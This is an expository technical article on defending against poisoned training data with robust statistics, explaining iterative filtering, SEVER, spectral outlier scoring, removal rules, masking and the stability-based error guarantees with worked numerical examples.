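# Iterative filtering and SEVER: removing poisoned training points with robust statistics

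## Poisoned training data and why distance checks fail in high dimensions

Iterative filtering and SEVER are defences against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading examples in a machine-learning system's training data. Iterative filtering comes from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. An analyst finds the direction in which the data has suspiciously high variance, removes the points responsible and repeats the process. SEVER extends this technique to the training of predictive models.

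Spam filtering is a well-documented case of poisoned training data. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Google keeps a reputation score for every sender of email, based partly on clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Anyone who controls many accounts can therefore influence the scores. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a Connecticut spammer for using phony webmail accounts to mark messages as "not spam". *Spam or ham?*, by Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), studied similar fraudulent reports from large numbers of compromised accounts controlled by bots. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting spam in bulk as legitimate mail. He recommends limiting how many examples any one user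 can contribute. That makes an attack harder, but Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers create accounts by the thousand.

The defender has a dataset in which a fraction ε of the points is poisoned. She may know a rough upper limit for ε, but not which points are poisoned, and she has to assume that a single attacker chose them all to work together.

### What the adversary may do

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the usual formal version, the "strong contamination model". An adversary inspects n points drawn independently from a clean distribution and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The analyst receives the resulting "ε-corrupted" set, with no mark on the false points. The model places no limit on the adversary's computing power, but it keeps ε below one half, because at one half the adversary could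 supply a second dataset as large and as plausible as the real one.

An inlier is a point drawn from the clean distribution. In this literature, an outlier is any point the adversary added, whether or not it looks unusual. Much of the difficulty comes from outliers that look entirely normal.

In the weaker case of additive contamination, the adversary can add points but not delete them. The classical form is Peter Huber's model, in which the data come from a mixture (1−ε)X + εN, where X is the clean distribution and N is a noise distribution that the adversary fixes without seeing the sample. Fake "not spam" votes are mostly additive, since a spammer can cast votes but cannot erase those of honest users. An adversary who can delete points can also bias the remaining honest data by choosing which inliers to remove.

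### Mean, covariance and the top eigenvector

A learning system usually represents each example as a list of d numbers, such as the counts of d different words in an email. This list is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is often in the thousands. The mean of a dataset is the point found by averaging each coordinate over all the examples.

A direction is an arrow v of length one. The projection of a point x onto v is the number v·x = v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d, which measures how far x lies along the arrow. Projecting every point in a dataset gives a set of numbers, and their variance is the average squared deviation from their mean. Different directions generally give different variances.

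The d × d covariance matrix Σ determines all these variances. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over the dataset, of the deviation in coordinate i multiplied by the deviation in coordinate j. The variance along v is then vᵀΣv. Suppose two word counts each have variance 2 and, because the words tend to occur together, the entry linking them is 1. The variance is 3 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, 1 along (1, −1)/√2, and between 1 and 3 along every other direction. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. The top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance, and the top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. In this example, they are (1, 1)/√2 and 3. Standard software computes both quickly even when d is large, so the analyst doesn't have to search through all directions.

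### One coordinate: the median is enough

When the data has a single coordinate, the median has long been a good solution to the defender's problem. The mean fails because an adversary can move it anywhere by placing one false point far enough away. The median is the middle value of the sorted data, so it depends only on how many points lie on either side of it.

If 10% of a sample consists of outliers far to the right and the rest comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1, the median moves to the point with 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the inliers below it. The error is 0.14 standard deviations, whether the outliers are at 10 or at ten million. An adversary who can also delete inliers can raise the error to 0.25 by replacing 10% of the sample, all from the left half, with such outliers. For a small outlier fraction ε, the error is of order ε, meaning at most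 a constant times ε. No estimator can improve on that order, because an adversary can make two Gaussians whose means differ by order ε produce identical contaminated data.

### Many coordinates: the √d problem

Discarding points that lie too far from the centre fails in high dimensions because clean points lie far from the centre too. Suppose that the inliers are standard Gaussian, with d independent coordinates of variance 1. An inlier's squared distance from the mean is a sum of d terms that average 1, so the distance is about √d, and its standard deviation is only about 0.7 in any large dimension. With d = 10,000, more than 99% of inliers lie between 98 and 102 units from their mean, so a cut-off much below 102 would discard a large share of the good data.

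An adversary can place 5% of the points exactly 100 units from the mean, all in the same direction. Each point passes the check, but together they move the mean by ε√d = 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. The average of a million clean points would be off by about √(d/n) = 0.1. Diakonikolas and Kane use this construction to show why pruning extreme points, although harmless and worth doing first, gives no useful guarantee by itself.

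A more careful analyst could also compare the points with one another. Two inliers are typically √(2d) apart, about 141 units in this example, so outliers piled on one spot would be easy to detect. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, credit Kalai and colleagues with a similar defence in a related classification problem. Discarding pairs that lie too close together let an averaging method tolerate more noise, with the tolerable rate falling roughly as the inverse fourth root of the dimension instead of the inverse square root.

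Damage that grows as d^(1/4) is still substantial, and the Gaussian example shows how it arises. The adversary can draw each outlier from the inlier distribution and then shift it by d^(1/4), here 10 units, along a shared direction. The shift raises an outlier's squared distance to the true mean from about 10,000 to about 10,100, while the squared distances of inliers have a standard deviation of about 141. Distances between outliers have the same distribution as distances between inliers. The sample mean still moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, ten times ε.

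### Medians in many dimensions

The median works well in one dimension and has several generalizations to d dimensions, but the ones a computer can find quickly have the same √d factor in their error.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Let the adversary put his 5% of outliers at the mean plus 1 in every coordinate. This is the attack already described, with the diagonal as the shared direction, because a point displaced by 1 in each of d coordinates lies √d away. Every coordinate's median shifts by about 0.066, which looks negligible. But the shifts all have the same sign, and by Pythagoras 10,000 of them combine to 0.066 × 100 = 6.6 units. Against this particular attack, the coordinate-wise median does worse than the plain mean, which is off by 5. (The mean has no protection against outliers placed further out, of course, and the median does.)

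The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to all the data is smallest. In effect, each data point pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is, and the estimate settles where the forces balance. This limits the influence of a remote outlier. But the outliers all pull along v with full force, whereas the inliers lie about √d away in directions nearly at right angles to v. If the estimate has drifted t units along v, an average inlier pulls it back with a force of only about t/√d. The forces balance when (1−ε)t/√d ≈ ε, so the drift is t ≈ ε√d/(1−ε), or about 5.3 units in the running example. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, proved a lower bound of this order for a nearly identical set-up. They assumed access to the entire clean distribution, so more data would not help.

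Tukey's median avoids this problem. The one-dimensional argument holds along any direction v, so the median of the data's projections onto v lies within order ε of the true mean's projection. The distance between two points equals the largest gap between their projections over all directions. A point that matched the projected medians in every direction would therefore be within order ε of the true mean, whatever the dimension. Tukey's median is the "deepest" point, where a point's depth is the smallest number of data points that any cut through it leaves on one side. For Gaussian data, its error is also of order ε, whatever the dimension.

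It is hard to compute, however. Its definition involves infinitely many directions, and the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that a fast algorithm that always worked would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have none known. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a brute-force substitute that combines medians taken along a grid of directions, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with the dimension d. Ignoring constants, 50 dimensions require 2⁵⁰ directions, or about a quadrillion. Faster approximations exist, but they get less accurate as the dimension rises.

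### Only outliers that pull together matter

The defender cannot ignore points at distance √d, because they can do serious harm, and she cannot remove them, because nearly all her good data are there. She has a way out because she does not have to find every outlier.

Suppose the adversary scatters the poisoned 5% at a distance of 100 units in random directions. Nobody could tell these points from inliers, which are scattered the same way. In a sample of a million, there are 50,000 poisoned points, and their effects on the mean largely cancel. Their sum has a length of only about 100 × √50,000, or 22,400, so after division by a million they move the mean by about 0.02. That is less than the ordinary sampling error of 0.1, and far less than the shift of 5 that the same 50,000 points caused when they were lined up in one direction.

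So the outliers worth finding are those that push the mean in the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy". Unlike a single outlier, a conspiracy inflates the variance along its shared direction, so an eigenvector computation can find that direction. The outliers in the first attack above were unremarkable by distance, but when projected onto v they lie 100 standard deviations from the true mean. The defender can therefore search for a bad direction instead of individual bad points, which takes little computation.

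### Where the idea came from

Robust statistics dates from work by Tukey in 1960 and Huber in 1964. In the following decades, statisticians found many estimators that withstand a constant fraction of bad data in any dimension, but almost all of them are impractical to compute in high dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber complained that the recent proposals seemed unusable even on "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so".

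The spectral approach, which relies on eigenvalues, appeared in a neighbouring field. Klivans and colleagues wanted to learn a linear classifier from examples, some of which an adversary had corrupted, labels included. A simple method averages the positive examples and uses that average to orient the classifier. They observed that corrupted examples spoil the average most when they pull in roughly the same direction. Their algorithm therefore finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is suspiciously large, it deletes every example whose squared projection onto that direction exceeds a fixed threshold, and repeats. They proved that, with m examples in d dimensions, each round deletes at least 4m·log(m)/d corrupted examples and at most 6d·log(m) clean ones, a ratio of at least 2m/(3d²). Since m in their proof is of order d³ or more, the clean losses are comparatively small.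 With this algorithm, the tolerable noise rate for clean data spread uniformly over a ball shrank only with the logarithm of the dimension.

In 2016 two groups independently applied the idea to estimating means and covariances. Lai and colleagues were wary of relying on the top eigenvector alone because an adversary can manipulate it. A few outliers placed symmetrically, far out on both sides of the mean, create a direction of huge variance without moving the mean, while the harmful outliers sit closer in along another direction. Their algorithm therefore first reduces the influence of distant points, then splits the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least. In the low-variance half, it can safely use the ordinary mean. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension remains, where it uses the median. For Gaussian data with equal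 variance in all directions, the error grows as ε√(log d). With d = 10,000, the dimension contributes a factor of about 3, compared with 100 for the geometric median (ignoring constants). Lai and colleagues report that their code handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

In the other paper, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, first circulated the same year, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (journal version 2019) gave two algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. One uses convex optimisation, and the other, which they called a filter, repeatedly removes points. They acknowledge the parallel with the 2009 work, whose fixed threshold led to errors that still grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Compared with Lai and colleagues, they obtained stronger guarantees for Gaussians but covered a narrower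 range of distributions. Neither result contradicts the NP-hardness of Tukey's median, which concerns worst-case datasets. When the inliers come from a well-behaved distribution, any accurate estimate of the mean must lie close to Tukey's median, and an algorithm can find such an estimate without computing the median itself.

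## How the filter scores and removes points

When a group of outliers pulls the mean in one direction, it also raises the variance in that direction. The filter works because any pull large enough to do harm raises the variance substantially.

### The variance a shifted mean must add

Suppose the inliers have mean 0 and variance 1 along a direction v, and a fraction ε of outliers moves the overall mean by δ along v. Because the inliers have mean 0, the outliers' mean along v must be δ/ε. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the outliers' average squared distance from 0 along v is at least (δ/ε)². Since they are a fraction ε of the data, they add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the average squared distance over all the data.

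The exact figure is slightly lower, because variance measures spread around the data's own mean, which the outliers have moved. Diakonikolas and Kane use an identity that splits the variance along v into three terms:

(1−ε) × (inlier variance) + ε × (outlier variance) + ε(1−ε) × (gap between the inlier mean and the outlier mean)²

The adversary can make the outlier variance zero by putting all his points on one spot, but the gap still adds (1−ε)δ²/ε to the variance, where δ is how far the mean moves. With 5% outliers, moving the mean by 1 adds 19 to a variance that should be 1. Moving it by 0.1 adds 0.19, and moving it by 0.05 adds only about 0.05.

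The dimension d appears nowhere in this formula, so the variance test, unlike a distance check, does not get weaker as d grows.

The formula also bounds the shift in the mean when the variance is known. If ε is 5% and no direction has variance above 1.1, outliers that the adversary added can have moved the mean by at most 0.09. The limit rises to 0.14 if the adversary can also delete inliers. Removing the 5% of inliers that lie furthest out along v lowers the variance of the rest from 1 to about 0.76, so his outliers can add more variance before the total reaches 1.1. These figures ignore sampling error. A small top eigenvalue therefore certifies that the ordinary mean is close to the true mean, even if many outliers remain in the data.

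A large eigenvalue can occur even when the mean is correct, because outliers placed symmetrically around the mean also produce one. The filter removes these outliers anyway, since they are of no use to the analyst and may be hiding others.

### The loop

The filter repeats five steps:

1. Compute the mean of the current points.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, its top eigenvalue and its top eigenvector v.
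3. If the top eigenvalue is below a chosen limit, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, give each point x the outlier score (v·(x − mean))².
5. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and go back to step 1.

The limit in step 3 depends on what the analyst knows about clean data. If she knows that the inliers are roughly Gaussian and has rescaled them to variance 1 in every direction, the limit is 1 plus a constant times ε·log(1/ε). *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that the published code uses 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), which is 1.45 for ε = 5%. If she knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, she needs a looser limit, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use 9. The looser limit lets outliers shift the mean further. With inliers of variance 1, outliers making up 5% of the data could move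 the mean by 0.65 before the eigenvalue reached 9.

Before the first round, the analyst discards points that lie extremely far from the rest. Most removal rules compare each score with the highest one, so a single extreme point can delay the removal of other outliers. If one outlier lies 200 units from the clean points' mean and 499 lie 20 units from it in the same direction, the extreme point scores about 110 times as high as each of the others, and the first round will probably remove only that point.

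The average score is the variance along v, so the scores of n points add up to n times the top eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is far above 1, most of that total must come from outliers. Several removal rules use this property.

In an example with 10,000 points in 400 dimensions, 9,500 are inliers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the adversary places the other 500 at a single point along v, 20 units from the true mean. Identical outliers would be easy to find by other means, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Inliers also lie about √400 = 20 units from the mean, so a distance check can't distinguish the outliers. The outliers move the mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. By the identity above, the variance along v is 0.95 + 0.0475 × 400 = 19.95, and the computed top eigenvector points almost exactly along v.

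Each outlier lies 19 units from the shifted mean and scores 361. An inlier scores 2 on average, with 1 coming from its own variance and 1 from the shift in the mean. The outliers are only 5% of the points, but they account for 180,500 of the total score of 199,500, or about 90%.

### A cutoff based on the expected tail

If the analyst knows how quickly the tails of clean data thin out, she can look for a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data would produce. For standard Gaussian inliers, at most a fraction 2e^(−T²/2) lies farther than T from the true mean in any one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues search for a T at which the fraction of points farther out than T plus an allowance exceeds 8e^(−T²/2), apart from a small correction, and remove those points. Since clean data could account for only about a quarter of the removed points, most must be outliers.

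The filter includes the allowance because the current mean may be wrong. If the top eigenvalue is 1+λ, the mean's error is at most roughly √(ελ) by the variance argument, and the allowance is three times that amount. In the example, √(ελ) is 0.97, very close to the actual shift of 1.0, and the allowance is 2.9. Any cutoff between about 6 and 19 units from the current mean then satisfies the condition and removes all 500 outliers and almost certainly no inliers.

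This rule depends on a trustworthy tail bound. Real data often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a cutoff based on the wrong tail can delete many genuine but unusual points. If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is bounded, she has no sound basis for a fixed cutoff, because inliers may also lie far from the mean.

### A random threshold

A random threshold needs no tail bound. The analyst draws a number uniformly between zero and the highest score, M, and removes every point that scores at least that much. A point with score s is therefore removed with probability s/M, so the expected numbers of outliers and inliers removed are in the same ratio as the total scores of the two groups. This holds however the adversary arranges his points. With a fixed cutoff, he might arrange them so that most of the points beyond it are inliers.

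Diakonikolas and colleagues state the rule in terms of distance instead of squared distance. They multiply the largest distance by a random number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, which makes larger values more likely. Z² is uniform, so this is the same rule.

In the 400-dimensional example, all the outliers share the highest score, 361, so any threshold removes all 500. The expected number of inliers lost is 9,500 × 2/361, or about 53, but the actual number varies widely between draws. The highest inlier score is typically about 24, so in roughly 93% of draws the threshold lies above every inlier score and the filter removes no inliers. In about 1% of draws the threshold falls below 4, and the filter removes 1,500 inliers or more. Most of the inliers removed are on the negative side, because the outliers have shifted the mean to +1 and made those inliers look more extreme. A threshold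 of exactly 4 would leave the mean of the surviving inliers about 0.28 too high along v.

The analyst can reduce the risk by measuring scores from the median of the projections instead of their mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that this gave lower error in practice. In the example, the median moves by only 0.07. An inlier's average score falls from 2 to about 1, and the expected number of inliers lost falls from 53 to 24.

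### Independent removal and down-weighting

The analyst can also remove each point independently with probability s/M, rather than drawing one random threshold for all of them. The expected losses are the same, but the outcome varies less. In the example, all the outliers are still removed, along with about 53 inliers, give or take 7. Each round removes the highest-scoring point, for which s/M = 1, so the loop cannot run for more rounds than there are points. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a careful analysis of independent removal shows that the probability of failure is exponentially small in the number of outliers. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) applies independent removal to problems in which only a few coordinates matter.

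Random removal is older than the filter. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, used it to recover the main directions of variation in contaminated data rather than the mean. Their algorithm alternates between computing those directions and deleting one random point, so removing 500 outliers takes at least 500 rounds. According to *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a point's chance of deletion is proportional to its summed squared projections onto the current directions, which is essentially the filter's score extended to several directions. The algorithm has no eigenvalue test for when to stop, so it keeps the result of every round and picks the best at the end, using a measure of variance that ignores the most extreme points.

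Down-weighting is deterministic, so the analyst gets the same answer every time. Each point starts with weight 1 and loses a fraction s/M of its weight in each round, and the analyst computes weighted means and covariances. In the example, the outliers drop to zero weight immediately, while the 9,500 inliers lose weight equal to 53 whole points, spread thinly over all of them.

Down-weighting can be slow. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a round may bring only one point's weight to zero, so the loop may need as many rounds as there are outliers. Random rules usually remove several points per round. They report that in experiments on real datasets with planted outliers, randomized filtering typically finished within a small constant number of rounds.

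They also give a less obvious argument for the single random threshold, despite its wider spread of outcomes. On average, a round removes at least as many outliers as inliers. If a rule sometimes does much worse than that average, it must do better at other times, so a rule that fails more often can also beat the guarantee more often. The single threshold is therefore reasonable if the analyst can run the filter several times and check the results. An analyst who gets only one attempt may prefer independent removal or down-weighting.

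### Scoring only the top ε fraction

All the rules based on s/M require the outliers to account for at least half of the total score. In the example, they accounted for 90% because the variance was nearly 20. When the variance is only moderately high, the inliers' ordinary scatter can contribute more to the total than the outliers do.

Suppose the adversary moves his 500 points in from 20 units to 4. The mean shifts by 0.2, and the variance along v is 1.71. Each outlier now scores 14.4, for a total of 7,220, while the inliers' small scores add up to 9,880. If the highest score in the data is 16, which is typical for the most extreme of 9,500 inliers, a random threshold would remove about 617 inliers and 451 outliers on average. The filter would be doing more harm to the clean data than to the poison. (This assumes for simplicity that the top eigenvector is exactly v.)

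Diakonikolas and Kane avoid the problem with what they call a universal filter. It computes the same scores, keeps the highest εn, and sets the rest to zero. A point with score zero cannot be removed. The analyst then applies any of the random or down-weighting rules to the new scores.

In the example, the top 500 scores belong to about 498 outliers and 2 inliers. The other 9,498 inliers, which held nearly all of the clean score, are now safe from removal. A random threshold between 0 and 16 falls below 14.4 in about 90% of draws, and the filter then removes all 500 points. Otherwise, it removes only one or two extreme inliers and runs again.

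Counting only the εn highest scores works for two reasons. First, there are at most εn outliers, so the εn highest scores must add up to at least as much as the outliers' scores, even if some outliers are not among them. Second, a small fraction of the inliers can account for only a limited share of the clean variance. For a Gaussian, the most extreme 5% of points account for about 28% of the variance, so with ε = 0.05 the inliers among the highest scores can contribute at most about 28% of the usual clean score, compared with 100% when every point counts.

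The universal filter does not need the tail bound that the fixed cutoff relies on, but it still requires that no small group of inliers has too much influence on the mean or variance. The analyst must also supply ε, which the plain random threshold uses only in its stopping rule.

### Why one round may not be enough

An adversary can use some of his outliers to hide others, which statisticians call masking. Suppose he has the same 500 points in 400 dimensions. He puts 50 of them at +20 and 50 at −20 along one direction u, where they cancel out and don't move the mean. He puts the other 400 at distance 8 along a perpendicular direction w, where they move the mean by 0.32.

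The variance is 4.95 along u and 3.41 along w, so the filter scores points along u in the first round. The 100 decoys score 400 each. The 400 harmful outliers score close to zero, less than a typical inlier, so they look clean if judged by this round alone. A random threshold removes all the decoys and about 24 inliers on average.

In the second round, the analyst recomputes the covariance matrix. The variance is now largest along w, and each harmful outlier scores about 59, while inliers average 1.1. Another random threshold removes all 400 harmful outliers, along with an expected 178 or so inliers. Over the two rounds, the analyst loses about 2% of her clean data, and the adversary no longer controls the mean.

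The adversary thus used a fifth of his outliers as decoys, which made the filter take one extra round. But scores from a single round don't reliably show which points are clean, so an analyst who wants a list of suspicious points should keep those removed in any round.

### The noise floor

These examples use the variances that a very large sample would give. In a finite sample, some directions have more variance than others by chance, and the top eigenvector is the most extreme of them. The filter must allow for this excess, or it will treat ordinary sampling noise as an attack.

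Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, calculated how far sampling raises the top eigenvalue above the true variance. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance tends to (1+√(d/n))² as the sample size n and the dimension d grow in a fixed ratio. With 10,000 points in 400 dimensions, √(d/n) is 0.2, so clean data have a top eigenvalue of about 1.44.

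A direction's excess variance affects the top sample eigenvalue only if it is large enough. Suppose one direction has true variance σ and every other direction has variance 1. If σ is at most 1+√(d/n), the top eigenvalue still tends to (1+√(d/n))², the same limit as when every direction has variance 1. If σ is larger, the top eigenvalue separates from the rest and tends to σ + (d/n)σ/(σ−1). In one simulation with 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the threshold was 1.71 and two directions had true variances of 3 and 4. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59.

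Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had already found this abrupt change for complex-valued Gaussian data, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The transition disappears when d/n tends to zero, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes, so any fixed excess becomes detectable with enough data.

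The eigenvector matters as much as the eigenvalue, because the filter scores points along it. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limit of its squared overlap with the true direction, a number between 0 (perpendicular) and 1 (identical). At or below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero. For the variance of 19.95 in the first example, the formula gives 0.998, so we could use the computed direction in place of v when scoring points there. For a variance of 1.3, just above the threshold of 1.2, it gives only about 0.49. The filter would then score points along a direction that is only partly right, and outliers would stand out much less.

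Now let the adversary of the 400-dimensional example be more cautious. He draws his 500 outliers from the inlier distribution shifted by 1.5 units along v. The variance along v is 1 + 0.0475 × 2.25, or about 1.11. This is below the threshold of 1.2, so the top eigenvalue stays near 1.44 and its eigenvector has almost nothing to do with v. The filter cannot find these outliers, but they move the mean by only 0.075, while the ordinary sampling error of 10,000 clean points is about 0.2. (The theorem assumes that all coordinates have the same distribution after rotation and rescaling. The mixture of inliers and outliers departs from that along v, so the threshold is an approximation here.)

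An attacker who goes right up to the threshold could shift his outliers by about 2.05 units, which would move the mean by 0.10. In general, the largest hidden shift in the mean is about √(ε × √(d/n)), the geometric mean of the outlier fraction and the sampling error. A geometric mean always lies between its two numbers, so the hidden shift is never much more than the larger of them. The analyst has to accept errors of both sizes anyway, because no estimator can avoid sampling error or an error of order ε. Outliers below the noise floor can make her estimate somewhat worse, but they cannot reproduce the earlier damage, which grew with √d.

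The noise floor also complicates the choice of stopping limit, because the limit of 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε) does not allow for sampling noise. In the first example the limit is 1.45, and the 9,500 inliers have a top eigenvalue of about 1.45 once the filter has removed every outlier, so the filter is about as likely to continue as to stop. With 1,000 dimensions and the same number of points, clean data would have a top eigenvalue of about 1.73, and the filter would keep deleting good points even though there was no attack.

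Diakonikolas and colleagues did not run into this problem in their tests on synthetic data because they used far larger samples. For 400 dimensions and 10% outliers, their formula gives a sample size of 400,000. At that size, noise raises the top eigenvalue only to about 1.06, well below the limit of 1.69. Anderson and Phillips studied samples with n close to or below d, and concluded that the limit needs an extra term involving √(d/n). With such adjustments, several robust methods came close to the error of the clean points' mean, even in very small samples, when the inliers were Gaussian with known covariance.

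## What the filter guarantees, and on what assumptions

A guarantee has to hold against every attack, including those nobody has thought of, so the only thing we can assume about the outliers is how many there are. All the other assumptions are about the inliers.

Some assumption about the inliers is unavoidable, as Diakonikolas and Kane show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose a distribution produces its own mean, x, with probability ε and otherwise never produces the same number twice. With clean data, an analyst can find the mean by waiting for a number to repeat. But an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the sample can delete the copies of x. The analyst then can't reliably estimate the mean, because the rest of the distribution may have any shape. The usual assumption, stability, rules out such heavy dependence on a small group of inliers.

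### Stability

Let S be the clean sample before the adversary touches it, and let μ be the true mean. Assume that the analyst has scaled the data so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction. S is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold in every direction v, whichever points someone deletes, as long as they make up at most a fraction ε of S:

1. The mean of the remaining points along v is within δ of the true mean along v.
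2. The average squared distance of the remaining points from μ along v is between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

So no small group of inliers has much influence on the mean or variance. The limits on these two influences match because, by the variance argument in the previous section, a fraction ε of the points that shifts the mean by δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance. The definition also requires δ to be at least ε.

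A very large standard Gaussian sample is stable with δ of about 0.11 when ε is 5%. Deleting the lowest 5% of points along v moves the mean most, raising it by 0.109. Deleting the 5% furthest from the mean changes the variance most, lowering it from 1 to 0.76. For δ²/ε to cover that drop of 0.24, δ must be at least 0.110, which also covers the shift in the mean.

The condition has to allow for deletions because the adversary may remove inliers, and because the filter itself removes some by mistake.

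In a finite sample, δ must also account for sampling error. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) uses separate parameters for the mean and the variance, because the usual single δ suits proofs that assume enough data to make sampling error negligible. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* also separates them. The distinction matters most for datasets close to the noise floor.

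### The certificate

If the clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable and the top eigenvalue of the corrupted data's covariance matrix is at most 1+λ, then the mean of the corrupted data is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean.

The proof by Diakonikolas and Kane extends that variance argument to finite samples and to adversaries who delete inliers. Let a be the mean of the inliers still in the data (the survivors), b the mean of the outliers, g the distance between a and b, and v the direction from a to b.

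1. The variance of the data along v is (1−ε) × (survivor variance) + ε × (outlier variance) + ε(1−ε)g².
2. This total is at most 1+λ, because no direction has a variance above the top eigenvalue.
3. The outlier variance is at least zero. The survivors are a large subset of a stable set, so their variance is at least about 1 − δ²/ε.
4. Subtracting these from the total leaves ε(1−ε)g² at most about λ + ε + δ²/ε. Since δ is at least ε, the middle term is no larger than the last. Hence g is at most a constant times √(λ/ε) + δ/ε.
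5. The mean of all the data is a + ε(b − a). By the first stability condition, a is within δ of the true mean. The other part has length εg, which is at most a constant times √(ελ) + δ. Adding the two gives the result.

For Gaussian inliers, a 5% outlier fraction and a top eigenvalue of 1.1, the outliers' pull εg is at most 0.14, as in the previous section. The deletions can shift the surviving inliers' mean by another 0.11, so the total error is at most 0.25. An adversary can nearly reach this bound by deleting the lowest 5% of the inliers along v and placing his outliers about 2.7 units out on the high side, which moves the mean by 0.24 and makes the variance along v exactly 1.1.

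The certificate covers only the estimate of the mean. Outliers can remain in data that passes the test, so the analyst cannot conclude that the remaining points are clean.

The proof also holds for weighted points, provided the weights are close to equal weights on the inliers. The analyst therefore needs to find weights, none much above 1/n, that give a small top eigenvalue. Such weights exist, because equal weights on the survivors meet both conditions. The filter is one way to find them. The convex-optimisation method is another, and it assumes only stability. It runs in polynomial time, but Diakonikolas and Kane call it quite slow.

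### Resilience

The first stability condition alone is enough if computing time does not matter. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a set (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1−ε of its points has a mean within σ of μ. Here σ is a distance and corresponds to δ.

Suppose that (1−ε)n of the n points are inliers and that they are resilient, meaning that the mean stays within σ of the true mean when any fraction of them up to ε/(1−ε) is removed. The analyst searches for any subset of (1−ε)n points that is equally resilient around some centre, and returns that centre. The subset may contain outliers, but it must share at least (1−2ε)n points with the inliers, which is all but a fraction ε/(1−ε) of either set. The mean of the shared points is therefore within σ of both the true mean and the returned centre, so the error is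 at most 2σ. For Gaussian inliers and 5% outliers, this bound is about 0.23 standard deviations.

The search takes exponential time because there may be a vast number of subsets to try. Variance is much easier to check, since one eigenvector computation covers every direction at once. Switching to variance loses little, because bounded variance implies resilience and Steinhardt and colleagues proved a partial converse. If every half of a set has a mean within σ of μ, then some half of the set has variance at most 288σ² in every direction.

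### Counting what the filter removes

The certificate applies once the eigenvalue is small. The remaining step is to prove that the filter makes it small without deleting too many inliers, and this proof uses the upper limit in the second stability condition.

Take the universal filter, which scores only the εn most extreme points along the top eigenvector. Diakonikolas and Kane show that while the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, these scores add up to at least 16/3 × nδ²/ε. The inliers among them contribute only slightly more than 2 × nδ²/ε, because deleting them from a stable set cannot change its variance by more than the definition allows. Inliers therefore hold less than half of the total score. (The proof needs δ and ε/δ to be small. With the Gaussian figures above, the limit would be 2.9, about twice the 1.45 in the published code.)

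Under any of the random removal rules, a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Each round therefore removes at least as many outliers as inliers on average. An unlucky run could still delete many inliers, so the proof tracks D, the number of inliers missing from the current data plus the number of outliers still in it.

If the adversary replaces εn points, D starts at 2εn, half of it from the inliers he deleted and half from the outliers he put in. Removing an outlier lowers D by one, and removing an inlier raises it by one. The expected change in each round is zero or negative, which makes D a supermartingale: whatever has happened so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present one. (Diakonikolas and Kane print "sub-martingale", which is the term for a quantity that tends to rise.)

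Suppose that D passes 6εn with probability p, and that we stop the filter the moment it does. The expected value of D at the stop is still at most 2εn. Since D is never negative, that expected value is also at least p × 6εn, so p is at most one third.

So with probability at least two thirds, the remaining set is never missing more than 6εn inliers. In that case, the scores keep their property in every round, and when the loop ends, the certificate bounds the error by O(δ).

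The constants in the guarantee are poor. With 10,000 points and 500 replacements, D starts at 1,000 and the proof allows it to reach 3,000. The clean sample must therefore be stable under the loss of 30% of its points rather than 5%, which for Gaussian inliers raises δ from 0.11 to about 0.5. By comparison, the expected losses in the previous section's worked examples were at most a few hundred inliers.

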